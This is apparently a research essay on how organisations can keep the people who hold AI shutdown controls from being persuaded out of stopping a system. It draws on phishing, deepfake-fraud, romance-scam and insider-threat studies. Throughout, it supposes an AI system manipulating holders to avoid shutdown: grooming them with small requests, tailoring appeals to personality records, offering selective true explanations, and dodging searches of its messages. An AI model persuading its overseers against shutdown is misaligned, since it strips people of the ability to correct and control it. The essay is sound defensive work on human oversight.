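Many fraud researchers distinguish two ways of handling a message. In heuristic processing, a person relies on quick cues such as a familiar logo. In systematic processing, the person examines the content and compares it with what they know. The standard advice to slow down and think assumes that systematic processing protects people.

The data are weaker than the theory. The 2023 review covered 17 studies, but only three gave figures for the two kinds of processing. In two of them, people who reported more systematic processing were more suspicious of a phishing message or trusted it less, by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. In the third, which measured susceptibility itself, quick processing raised susceptibility (an effect of 0.287) and careful processing made practically no difference (−0.005). Haste may therefore be harmful, and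 extra deliberation may not help much. The researchers generally measured both kinds of processing by asking people afterwards how they had thought, which is unreliable.

An older experiment suggests that it helps to test the idea that somebody might be deceiving you. Stefano Grazioli asked 80 business students to judge a trading website. Those who detected the deception were better at testing this idea than those who missed it, but they noticed no more clues.

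Someone who holds the shutdown controls could think carefully about an AI system's explanation and still reach the wrong conclusion if every fact they considered came from the system. Careful reading also exposes them to more of the system's arguments, and in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, larger numbers of factual claims were associated with greater persuasion. Testing for deception requires evidence that the system did not supply, and someone who is good at finding such evidence in a laboratory may have none during an alert.

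### Employees who can authorise payments

Staff who can send their employer's money are the closest workplace parallel in fraud research to people who hold shutdown controls. They have real authority and normally use it in good faith, but criminals try to talk them into misusing it. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or a supplier and asks for a transfer, usually by email. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about it in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint.

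Only 135 of those complaints mentioned AI, and they accounted for about 1% of the losses. These figures are a poor measure of how often criminals used AI. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, analysts applied the AI label only when the complainant had mentioned AI, and the victim of a good fake may never learn that it was fake.

The engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) in this way in January 2024. The South China Morning Post reported that a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. He suspected phishing, but according to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024), he dropped his doubts after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues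 he knew. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation. Over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters, Dezeen reported, and Arup said that none of its internal systems had been compromised.

Such frauds usually combine urgency, secrecy and apparent rank. One case is not enough to separate their effects, but lack of time is not a good explanation here, because the employee had a week to reconsider. Secrecy explains more, because it gave him a reason not to mention the payments to anyone who might have recognised the fraud. Rank made the order plausible, and the familiar faces seem to have overcome his correct suspicion.

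Rank may sway people whatever their general attitude to authority. DeLiema and colleagues surveyed 3,087 American adults and found no relationship between attitudes to authority and losing money to a scam. But a study of 588 service employees in the review by Norris and colleagues found that the more obedient were more likely to give away information. Most tests of phishing susceptibility measure whether people recognise phishing messages, and Arup's employee did recognise one, so a test would probably not have rejected him.

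The South China Morning Post reported another Hong Kong case, in which an employee sent HK$4 million to fraudsters on the day of a video call with a fake chief financial officer. She too found out by checking. Both employees could settle the matter by asking whether the executive had given the order. A holder of shutdown controls can do the same if a message claims that a director wants a run to continue. But if the dispute is about what the AI system was doing when the alert fired, there may be nobody to call who knows.

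### What screening could achieve

Researchers are still looking for a usable test. *Profiling User Vulnerability to Phishing Through Psychological and Behavioral Factors* (2026) aims to use a person's traits to estimate their risk reliably. An employer could use such an estimate to keep susceptible people out of jobs with shutdown authority, but the associations found so far between traits and susceptibility are much too weak for that.

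One result from DeLiema and colleagues shows why a trait linked to being scammed can still be of little use for screening staff. Among people who believed most strongly that one person's gain is another's loss, 25% had lost money to a scam in the past year, compared with 14% of those who believed it least. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, the figures were 21% and 14%. An employer who rejected the quarter of applicants with the strongest such beliefs would reduce the share of victims among the rest only from about 19% to about 18%, and three out of four of the rejected applicants would not have been victims.

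The correlation of −0.30 between cognition and susceptibility is no more useful for screening. If both scores follow a bell curve, a person in the upper half for cognition has about a 60% chance of being in the less susceptible half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

Even in the lowest-risk quarter of the survey by DeLiema and colleagues, 14% of people lost money. If ten holders all came from that quarter, and each had an independent 14% chance of giving in to a persuader, the chance that at least one would give in would be 78%. Real holders facing a real AI system could do better or worse, but a selection test improves only the average, and a persuader that can try everyone benefits from any one holder's weakest moment.

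Tests based on ordinary fraud have a further limitation. Norris and colleagues note that fraudsters send most phishing emails more or less at random and in huge numbers, so the resulting data show who falls for a message that wasn't tailored to them. *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024) describes research in which the effect of a phishing email depended on the combination of the target's personality and the principle of persuasion used. A person who ignores appeals to authority may respond to an appeal to consistency. An AI system that learns from each conversation can look for the approach that works on a particular holder, so a low score for susceptibility to one approach is weak evidence that the holder will resist others.

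A detailed test could even help the persuader. *Willing to Be Scammed*, a doctoral thesis, developed a questionnaire that measures susceptibility to persuasion through four factors: authority, social influence, self-control and the need for consistency. An organisation that gave it to everyone who holds the shutdown controls would have a record of how best to persuade each of them. If the AI system could read the personnel files, the test might do more harm than good.

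Selecting for suspicion also has a drawback. In an experiment that Norris and colleagues review, students who were generally suspicious of communication were less likely to fall for phishing, but they also cite evidence that distrustful people may reject genuine messages. A holder who disbelieves everything the system reports would be hard to talk out of a shutdown, but might order many unnecessary ones. Rejecting applicants because of an immigrant background, their age or a history of depression would be unjust, however accurately these predict who is easily persuaded, and in many countries it would be unlawful.

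Limited screening still makes sense. A company needs few holders and may have many qualified candidates, so it can reject some good ones for a small improvement. The most defensible checks concern the job itself. An employer can test what candidates know about the system, since knowledge has a better record than confidence. It can also give them simulated alerts in which some of the system's explanations are false, and see whether they look for independent evidence. Some of the explanations would have to be true, or the test would reward people who always press stop. Nobody seems to have shown that doing well on such a test predicts resistance to a persuasive AI system, so the other safeguards should still apply to holders who pass.

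An employer can also ask about temporary problems without treating them as permanent defects. A holder who has just lost a parent or is in serious financial trouble could ask to step aside for a few weeks without penalty. The evidence that such events make people easier to persuade is too weak to justify compulsory removal, which would also teach staff to hide their difficulties.

An organisation cannot make an engineer less extraverted, but it can decide how much other work the engineer has during a shift and whether there is a colleague to ask. It can also require holders to confirm instructions through a channel that the system cannot reach, and forbid everyone, including executives, from demanding secrecy about a shutdown decision. The University of Twente's *One in six Dutch citizens falls victim to fraudsters* gives the public similar advice, suggesting that people avoid hasty decisions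 and double-check before paying. Such rules apply to every holder, whatever their personality. At Arup, a check with headquarters before the first of the 15 transfers would probably have prevented the whole loss.

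## Repeated attempts, and how much training helps

Human persuaders usually give up after repeated failures, because each attempt takes time and patience. An AI system has much less reason to stop, and it may be able to approach everyone who holds the shutdown controls. Over many attempts, even a small chance of success each time can add up to a large chance that at least one succeeds.

### The arithmetic of persistence

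Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt at persuasion independently succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

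If each attempt to talk a holder out of a shutdown has a 1% chance of success, and a system makes ten attempts on each of 20 holders, the chance that at least one of the 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Training that halved the chance per attempt to 0.5% would still leave a 63% chance of at least one success, and the system could cancel that gain by doubling its attempts to 400. To keep the overall chance below 10% over 200 attempts, training would have to reduce the chance per attempt from 1% to about 0.05%.

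Nobody has measured the real rate for holders, but 1% is about right for ordinary phishing. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* quotes median click rates of 1.4% for imitation phishing emails and 2% for imitations sent by phone. Clicking on a link, however, takes a second and seems harmless, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a holder would give up a justified shutdown.

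### When one attempt affects the next

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some people are easier to fool than others. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight monthly rounds of imitation phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. On average, an email fooled about 12.7% of its recipients. If the attempts had been independent, roughly 65% of employees would have fallen for at least one, but only 56% did, because some people failed repeatedly. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* found the same pattern in 17 rounds of emails to 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.25% for those who had not, and most of this gap came from lasting differences between people.

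Such differences can protect a single holder, but not a group in which persuading any one member is enough. If nine of ten holders never give in and the tenth gives in to 10% of attempts, the average is again 1%. A persuader that picked one holder at random and made all 200 attempts on that person would have about a 10% chance of success. If it made 20 attempts on each of the ten, its chance would be 88%.

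A refusal can also change the next attempt's chance of success, because the holder may become wary or the persuader may learn what to say differently. If every attempt has a 1% chance, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts is 18%. If the chance starts at 1% but rises by a tenth after each refusal, that probability is 44%. If it halves after each refusal, the probability never exceeds 2%, however long the persuader continues. So persistence is a serious danger only if the persuader learns at least as fast as holders become wary.

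The phishing data give little reason to expect that people will become wary enough to resist repeated attempts. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, people who had clicked once were especially likely to click again when the next email used similar cues. A persuader could also learn a lot by trying different messages. In the study by Ho and colleagues, 1.8% of recipients fell for the weakest email and 30.8% for the strongest, which was about holidays. Another email about staff benefits, on insurance enrolment, fooled 7.6%, so a persuader that switched from insurance to holidays would have quadrupled its success rate. Hundreds of employees avoided seven emails in a row and then fell for the eighth.

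### How long frauds build compliance

A persuader may also use its early attempts to prepare for a later one. For *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, Whitty (2013) interviewed 20 victims of online romance fraud, 16 of whom had lost money (£300 to £240,000). Her model has seven stages, starting with a person who hopes to find an ideal partner and a false profile that seems to offer one.

In the third stage, which Whitty calls grooming, the fraudster builds trust, often for months. Regular emails and evening chats become part of the victim's day, and the victim confides hopes and insecurities. Towards the end of this stage, the fraudster may ask for a small gift as a test. In the fourth stage, the fraudster asks for money, either in small amounts that grow or for a sudden crisis that leaves no time to check. One woman sent more than £90,000 in a weekend after about a month of grooming.

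Refusing doesn't necessarily end the fraud. The fraudster may go back to grooming and ask again later, or follow a large request with a smaller one. One victim who couldn't afford £2,000 for an air fare sent half. The fifth stage consists of further requests. In the sixth, which only a few victims reached, the fraudster pressed them into sexual acts on camera. The last stage is a new fraud on the same person. One man had been a victim more than 40 times. Another had recognised a fraud after two weeks, but during the interview it emerged that he was in the middle of a second one, in which the fraudster had waited over a year before asking for money.

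Isolation from other advisers appears in the interviews, although the model does not treat it as a separate stage. Most victims said a friend or relative had at some point told them they were being duped, and they had dismissed the warning. Some had cut back on other social contact. Many asked for proof and worked hard to check it, but the boarding passes and official letters they checked came from the fraudster.

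Only some of these steps have experimental support. Whitty cites a 1966 paper by Freedman and Fraser, who found that people who agree to a small first request are more inclined to agree to later ones. She attributes this to their wish to be consistent. The week-long study by Gressel and colleagues adds some evidence that trust built in a chat can lead people to grant a harmless request. The evidence for the other steps, including the return to grooming after a refusal and the dismissal of friends' warnings, comes from victims' memories. Only four people lost nothing, which is too few to show which steps made the difference.

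Later research has not removed this weakness. In *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?*, Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues reviewed work from 2000 to 2021 and found that Whitty's model was the dominant framework and that most studies focused on victims. In *Fake it till you make it*, Asyalı and colleagues (2026) propose a model of long investment frauds in which trust and commitment are also central.

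Gradual commitment is a plausible risk even though holders are not looking for love and their colleagues can see much of what they do. Ordinary work builds trust and leads to small requests without anyone planning it. A system might ask for five more minutes to finish a task, or offer its own summary in place of a raw log. A holder who has accepted its explanations of 20 minor alerts has formed a habit, even if all 20 were true, and may find it awkward to reject the next one.

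### What phishing training changed

The usual way to make employees harder to deceive is embedded training, in which an employer sends fake phishing emails and shows a page of advice to anyone who falls for one. Two large randomised experiments have tested this training on people doing their normal jobs.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. Each received eight simulated phishing emails, and a random half were shown a training page if they took a dangerous action, such as entering a password. At least once, 32.1% of employees clicked and 25.4% took a dangerous action. The training seems to have done harm, since 801 people in the training group clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other group. One possible reason is false security, as 43% of those who remembered the training page in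 a later questionnaire said that seeing it had made them feel safe. But only 151 people completed the questionnaire. Reading the training page was also optional, so the study doesn't show what compulsory training would do.

Ho and colleagues compared four kinds of training page with a control group that saw only an error message. After one month, 9.7% of all employees had failed, and after eight months, 56% had. Training lowered the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. Employees who had completed the compulsory annual security course in the past month failed about as often as those who were overdue for it.

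Other sources report much larger benefits, but they deserve much less weight than the randomised experiments. Security Today's *Report Reveals Security Training Reduces Global Phishing Click Rates by 86%* (2025) takes its figure from KnowBe4, a company that sells such training. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year of continuous training in which the share of successful phishing emails fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter, although at least 35.5% of employees still fell for one at some point. Both results are changes over time, and without an untrained group for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether the training or a change in the emails caused them. One email can fool 17 times as many people as another, so an organisation can halve its failure rate by sending emails that are easier to spot.

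One reason for the small effect is that employees hardly looked at the training. Ho and colleagues found that employees ended more than half of the sessions within ten seconds and completed only 24%. Employees who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who left theirs unfinished. With static pages, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. Employees chose whether to finish, so both figures may partly reflect differences between people who finish training and people who don't.

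Training may help more by reminding people than by teaching them. Ho and colleagues cite a later experiment by Lain's group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), in which training reduced failures slightly, but no more than emails that only warned people of consequences if they failed again.

Warnings at the moment of decision worked far better than training. Lain and colleagues divided the employees into three groups of about equal size. Those who saw no warning on the imitation emails clicked 3,964 times. Those who saw a short notice that the email looked suspicious clicked 1,427 times, and those who saw a detailed list of reasons clicked 1,289 times, which was not significantly fewer. However, the company put notices only on its imitations, never on genuine emails that looked odd, so a notice always meant the email was fake. A notice beside every message from an AI system would not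 tell holders which messages to distrust, and they would probably soon stop noticing it.

Holders of shutdown controls should be easier to train than hospital staff who want to get back to their patients. There are few holders, the subject is part of their job, and an employer can give them hours of practice. But phishing training is less useful to them because it teaches people to spot signs of forgery. Holders could be misled by a selection of true statements, which contains no such signs.

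### Fraud education and warnings about AI

Education can work well in the short term. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) gave about two thirds of some 2,000 American adults a three-minute video or a text about five techniques common in investment fraud, such as false urgency. Everyone then rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in several offers. The average rating for fraudulent offers was 5.4 without the lesson and between 3.0 and 3.2 with it, about 40% lower. Interest in a legitimate offer fell much less, so people had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

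Six months later, the effect of a single lesson had disappeared, but people who had received a reminder after three months were 9.5% less willing to invest in the frauds than the control group. The journal version (2022) concludes that the effects last at least three months "if, and only if, a reminder is provided". The choices were hypothetical, and even reminded participants were keener on the frauds than on the legitimate offers. The benefit was concentrated among people with higher cognitive ability and financial literacy, which is mildly encouraging for people who hold shutdown controls.

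An annual course is probably too infrequent. Ho and colleagues review earlier studies in which people's scores on security tests returned to their original level within four or five months, and one in which the gain was gone after a month.

A warning can also be about a particular persuader. Burke and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Scheibe and others, who telephoned past fraud victims to warn them about specific scams. Two to four weeks later, the victims were more resistant to telemarketing fraud, particularly to the scam they had been warned about.

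The closest test of forewarning for AI persuasion is *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In its two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a language model instructed to change their political views. Some of them first read a few sentences saying that such models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, some people were also told which way the model would argue, but this did not significantly reduce the change further. General trust in AI did not fall significantly.

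This is a large effect for such a simple measure. It need not conflict with the earlier finding that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, because a label only identifies the author, while this warning described an intention and a method. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises research suggesting that forewarning can prompt people to argue back in their minds, whereas disclosing that AI produced something tends to change how they judge it more than what they do with it.

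Holders may gain less from the warning than these participants did, because they already know that an AI system might try to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes straight after one conversation, so nobody knows whether the effect would last through months of daily contact. They also caution that warnings may work differently where facts are in dispute, as they would be during an alert. Halving the change in attitude may not halve the chance of a wrong decision. Even if it did, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one of the 200 attempts in the example succeeds.

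*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that people need to experience AI's failures as well as learn facts about it. It draws on psychologist William McGuire's 1961 theory, based on an analogy with vaccination, that meeting a weakened argument helps people build defences against a stronger one. The paper's case is conceptual. For people who hold shutdown controls, it would mean practising against a system that tries to mislead them, then seeing which of its claims were false or selective.

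### Whether better reporting makes up for it

Defenders of training can reply that clicks are the wrong measure. If training makes people report suspicious messages, one alert employee can protect everybody, even if others make as many mistakes as before. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, as quoted by DomainTools, supports them. It found that users with more recent training reported about 21% of phishing emails, compared with a base rate of 5%.

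Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, is reported with probability r, and otherwise has no effect. If the first report ends all further attempts, the chance that the persuader succeeds before anyone reports it is p / (p + r), even with unlimited attempts. With p at 1% and r at 5%, that is about 17%. Halving p reduces it to 9%, while raising r to 21% reduces it to less than 5%. On these assumptions, an increase in reporting of the size Verizon found lowers the persuader's chance of success more than halving the number of mistakes does.

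The assumptions are generous. People who trained recently may differ from the rest in other ways. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* found that clicking on an email and seeing the training page raised the chance of reporting the next one by only about 0.8 percentage points. Reports also come mostly from people who were not fooled. In the study by Lain and colleagues, only 6% of employees who took a dangerous action and saw no training page reported the email at once. A persuaded holder would probably be even less likely to report, because they would have noticed nothing wrong. Most importantly, a report ends the attempts only if somebody acts on it, for example by cutting off the system's access to all holders, and the persuader can continue while the report waits in a queue.

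Training that barely reduces mistakes can still be worth having if it teaches people to report suspicious messages, and some designs seem to do this better than others. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, people who clicked on a suspicious email clicked more often later, but training pages that explicitly urged them to report such emails could largely remove this increase. Lain and colleagues found that employees who were told their report was correct went on to report more.

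### Training for holders

No published study seems to have tested training for people who hold shutdown authority, so any programme has to draw on this evidence. The most promising approach is to train holders in a few actions they can take without first winning the argument.

The first is a rehearsed response. Holders could agree in advance on what to say when a system asks for more time or offers another explanation during an alert, for instance that they will read it after the stop. A fixed answer also guards against gradual commitment, because the holder doesn't have to decide whether each small request is reasonable. It should work even if the system has read the training manual. However, the holder will sometimes stop a run that one more log would have shown to be safe, and a rehearsed response doesn't help if the system persuades the holder that there is no real alert.

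Employers could also require holders to report any message in which the system, without being asked, discusses whether or when people should stop it, and any request to keep something from colleagues. "Report anything suspicious" is too vague for someone who talks to the system all day. Holders should report attempts they refused as well as those that worried them. If each of ten holders turns down one odd request and says nothing, nobody learns that there were ten. Sharing refusals quickly also makes the other holders wary before the persuader reaches them. Reports should carry no blame, or people who suspect they gave in will keep quiet.

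Practice in stopping a system deals with a different weakness, the reluctance to act that keeps pilots from abandoning unstable landings. Holders who have halted dozens of runs know which command to use and what happens next, and stopping one no longer feels drastic. Drills would also reveal technical faults like the failed automatic stop at OpenAI on 20 September. Drills should include refusing a restart, which a holder may have to do many times. People may start to mistake real alerts for drills, but employers can reduce this risk by waiting until staff have stopped the run before telling them it was a drill.

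A company can't easily tell from drills whether holders have become harder to persuade. To detect a fall in the success rate of persuasion from 1% to 0.5% per attempt with reasonable confidence, it would need roughly 4,700 simulated attempts on trained holders and as many on untrained ones. With 20 holders each drilled once a month, each set of attempts would take almost 20 years. The time from alert to halt and the share of approaches that holders report are much easier to measure, and a company could see within a few months whether they were improving.

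## Detecting a persuaded staff member and acting in time

Even good training will leave some holders open to persuasion, so an organisation also needs to notice when a holder has been persuaded and act before that person's decision does much harm. Insider-threat programs try to do this for thieves, saboteurs and spies, but a persuaded holder shows few of the signs they look for. Police and banks face a more similar problem when fraud victims insist that the fraudster is genuine.

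### How insider-threat programs work

A typical program draws on four kinds of information. Monitoring software records what employees do on the organisation's computers and which restricted rooms they enter, and flags unusual activity. Managers watch for warning signs such as sudden hostility or repeated rule-breaking. Colleagues report things that worry them. The employer also periodically repeats some of its pre-hiring checks, such as those on debts and criminal records.

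A team then weighs all this together. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's guide *Insider Threat Mitigation for U.S. Critical Infrastructure Entities* (2021) recommends including staff from human resources, security, IT, legal and privacy, because facts that look harmless separately may add up to a problem. A midnight login, for example, is more worrying if human resources knows that the same employee has just resigned and a supervisor has complained about missing files. The team often responds by offering help, such as financial counselling or crisis support. The guide considers employees and managers better "sensors" for potential threats than any software, provided they are willing to speak up.

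There is little evidence that insider threat programs work. Trzeciak's *Building an Effective Insider Risk Management Program* (2021) draws on two decades of research at Carnegie Mellon University's insider threat centre. It lists connecting scattered information and detecting blatant policy violations among the programs' successes, but says they have struggled to measure their own effectiveness and to respond early to the conditions that precede harm. Only 32% of practitioners could determine how effective their program was, according to an informal survey in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Insider Threat Programs* (2022) by INSA, an American intelligence and security association.

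### The critical path to a hostile act

The best-known account of how an employee becomes a threat is the critical path, which Shaw and Sellers set out in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015). It has four elements, which tend to accumulate in roughly this order:

- **Predispositions** are what a person brings to the job, such as a drinking problem, difficulty getting on with others, a history of breaking rules or contacts with an adversary.
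- **Stressors** are events that put the person under pressure, such as a bereavement, debt or a poor performance review.
- **Concerning behaviour** is what others could notice, such as quarrels, absences, security violations or unreported foreign travel.
- **Problematic organisational responses** include ignoring these signs, investigating them badly and reacting so harshly that the risk rises.

One of Shaw and Sellers's cases shows how the last element can matter. A company dismissed its chief information officer for monitoring senior executives' communications. Several years later he launched hacking attacks against it, and said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. Shaw and Sellers also cite a study in which dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the sabotage incidents against critical infrastructure information systems.

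The earlier elements were also common in studies of insiders. In research that Shaw and Sellers cite, 92% of insiders had experienced at least one negative event at work before giving protected information to a foreign government. In research on insider computer incidents, 80% of offenders had already come to their organisation's attention for concerning behaviour, which could be as minor as lateness.

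But these figures describe people investigators already knew were offenders. To find an offender in advance, an employer also needs to know how many innocent people fit the same description. Almost everyone has a stressful period at work at some point in their career. If one employee in five has at some point been late too often or quarrelled with a colleague, a workforce of 1,000 with a single offender contains about 200 innocent people who have shown the warning sign.

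MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, says in its guidance that the critical path model cannot predict insider acts, proactively detect malicious insiders or generate risk scores, and that nobody has validated it empirically for these purposes. Shaw and Sellers are more hopeful, and suggest that investigators might give an employee points for each risk factor and compare the total with known cases. But they concede that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established", and they present the model mainly as a way to assess employees who have already attracted attention.

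On the evidence so far, MITRE is right about screening. The model's warning about harsh responses is still worth keeping, because an organisation loses nothing by treating a holder under suspicion decently. The 80% figure does not prove that rudeness causes attacks, since dismissed employees may commit sabotage partly because they have a grievance and nothing left to lose.

### Rare events and false alarms

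The base rate is how common a condition is in the group being checked. When it is very low, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an organisation has 200 holders and a persuader has won over one of them. A test catches 80% of persuaded holders and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average it will raise 0.05 × 199, or about ten, false alarms, and the chance that any given alarm is right is

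(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.05 × 199) = 0.8 / 10.75, or about 7%.

For half of its alarms to be correct, the test could wrongly flag no more than 0.4% of the control holders who have not been persuaded. Running the original test every month would produce about 120 false alarms a year.

A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. Two such tests would both flag a persuaded holder 64% of the time and a sound one only 0.25% of the time, so about 56% of double alarms would be correct. However, requiring both tests to raise an alarm would miss more than a third of persuaded holders. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a tired, irritable engineer may look suspicious on both tests.

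The assumed test is more accurate than any lie detector. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examines the use of polygraphs, which record reactions such as breathing and heart rate during questioning, to screen staff in US security agencies. It considers a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and calls this more accurate than anyone should expect in practice. If 20 of 10,000 employees were serious violators, a threshold strict enough to catch 16 of them would also flag about 1,600 of the 9,980 innocent employees. At that false-alarm rate of 16%, testing the 200 holders would produce about 32 false alarms, and only about 2% of alarms would be correct.

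The committee cautioned that its numbers came from a simplified statistical model and that only their orders of magnitude were reliable. It also found that the base rate mattered far more than the test's accuracy. If a weaker polygraph were set to catch half of all liars and used on criminal suspects who each had a 50% chance of being guilty, about 81% of those it flagged would be guilty. In a workforce with one violator per thousand, about 0.4% of those it flagged would be violators. The committee stressed that these limits apply to any test of similar accuracy, so a newer technology would have to be much more accurate to avoid them.

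False alarms can waste investigators' time, alienate employees, drive good people away and make a threat worse, according to the CERT National Insider Threat Center's *Insider Threat Metrics and Measures of Effectiveness* (2019). A company with few engineers capable of judging an alert could lose more by alienating five of them than it gains from finding one who was persuaded. Passing a screening test is also dangerous if people trust the result too much. The National Academies' announcement *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to neglect other security measures.

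The same arithmetic suggests that organisations should examine decisions instead of screening people. When a holder dismisses an alert as false and it later proves genuine, persuasion is one of a few possible explanations. If persuasion accounts for one such mistake in five, the 80% test would be right in about 80% of the cases it flagged. This investigation comes too late for the original decision, but it could come in time for a request to restart the system or for the next alert.

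### Why persuasion leaves few traces

A polygraph is supposed to detect lying, and a persuaded holder who denies having been manipulated is telling the truth as they see it. The committee noted a related difficulty in ordinary screening, where no specific event is under investigation, so the questions have to be generic and people may not know whether their answers are truthful. The committee also thought screening might deter some violators even if it caught few, but deterrence cannot work on people who don't know they are doing anything wrong.

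Computer logs don't help much either. A persuaded holder of the shutdown controls can lawfully let a system run and leave only a short note that the alert was false. Thieves and fraudsters also tend to use their legitimate access during working hours, according to Trzeciak's summary of past incidents, but a thief has to copy something, and a fraudster has to alter a record or move money.

Programs that also cover unwitting insiders mostly look for problems other than a persuaded staff member. Trzeciak's definition includes harm through a "lack of action", but his four categories of incident are accidental disclosure, malicious software that enters through a trick such as phishing, lost paper records and lost equipment.

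The critical path also fits this threat poorly. It assumes that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", but a persuader might win over a contented engineer. There may also be no preparation for others to observe. A spy usually has to plan, meet a handler and pass on material, often for years, whereas a holder of shutdown controls can make a harmful decision within half an hour of the first suspicious message. A team that reviews behavioural indicators once a week would learn of it days later.

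The holder may also defend the system that persuaded them. Someone who has accepted the system's explanation of an alert will probably repeat it to investigators in good faith, and may take their questions as signs of ignorance or hostility. If the system made only true statements, the investigators won't find a lie to expose.

Unlike fraud investigators, organisations can keep a complete record of what an AI system wrote to the people who hold its shutdown controls. Reviewers can search it for pressure, flattery, requests for secrecy or unprompted arguments about shutdown. However, MITRE reports that language and sentiment analysis of employees' own messages flags too much irrelevant material to find insiders proactively. The same techniques can help investigators once other evidence has raised a suspicion. Searching the system's messages might work better, since a persuader may make many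 attempts for each success and the base rate of attempts would be higher. It would also intrude less on staff. Nobody seems to have tested it, though, and a system with information about the search could avoid the obvious phrases.

### What colleagues notice and report

Because software detects so little, much depends on a holder's coworkers. They might notice that someone who used to stop runs readily now explains alerts away or repeats the system's arguments almost word for word. Research on insider attacks gives some idea of how often colleagues know something is wrong, but much less of how often they report it.

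Shaw and Sellers cite a study of insider attacks on information systems in the financial sector. The insider's planning was noticeable in 37% of cases. In 31%, somebody else had specific information about the insider's plans, intentions or activities, and coworkers were among those who knew in 64% of those cases. Coworkers therefore had specific knowledge in about one attack in five. Their reports are worth having, but a program that relied on them would have had no specific information about most attacks, even if every coworker who knew had spoken up.

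Many coworkers don't speak up. Shaw and Sellers don't give a rate, but they describe coworkers who keep quiet because they fear ruining a person's career or provoking retaliation, or because they believe management favours that person. Coworkers of someone who holds shutdown controls would have the same reasons to stay silent, and staff at AI companies may have further reasons to fear speaking up.

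Persuasion makes reporting harder still, because colleagues may not recognise it. Arguing openly that a run should continue is a normal part of the job. If the system has talked to the whole team, colleagues may also agree with the persuaded holder, and the person who still wants to stop the run will seem odd. This is a serious weakness in any scheme that relies on coworkers, since the system can reach them as well as the holder.

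A narrow reporting rule could help. Staff could report a specific event, such as a reversal during an alert or a refusal to let a second person see the raw logs, and let others judge the cause. This takes less courage than accusing a friend of having lost their judgement, and it gives the team something to check.

### When outsiders notice a fraud first

Fraud provides better evidence that outsiders can detect a deception before the victim does. Others can trace payments whatever the victim believes. Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Joint Operation By Police And Digital Payment Token Service Providers* (2026) describes how police and cryptocurrency companies analysed transactions on blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency payments. They identified more than 355 scam victims and prevented over $8.94 million in potential losses. Fintech News Singapore reported that, in another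 scheme, text messages to more than 14,200 potential victims whom banks had flagged in the first half of 2025 helped avert S$145 million in losses.

Companies that pay a fraudster often learn of the fraud from someone outside the company too. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), victims of business email fraud typically realise they have been defrauded when the real supplier sends a late-payment notice, or when somebody checks with the real company. If a staff member wrongly decides to let an AI system continue, there may be no outside party to notice the mistake and complain.

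Victims often dismiss warnings from friends and relatives, as Whitty found, and official warnings can fail too. *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* (Sun, 2025), a pair of speeches by a Singaporean minister of state, describes two victims. A 64-year-old woman met a man online who claimed to work on an oil rig and promised to marry her. She sent him around $400,000 over about two years, although her family and the police tried to convince her that he was a fraudster. She accepted it only after the police had spoken to her repeatedly. A 33-year-old man lost $200,000 to a romance and investment scam. After his banks and the police had warned him, he tried to borrow money from his parents to invest more.

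Singapore's banks and police use gentler measures before anyone freezes an account. Bank staff may call a customer about a suspicious transaction. Cooling periods delay certain high-risk steps, such as activating a new digital token, to give people time to reconsider. A trusted relative can also help, as in Sun's example of a victim who agrees to a joint account so that a sibling can monitor payments and advise against sending more.

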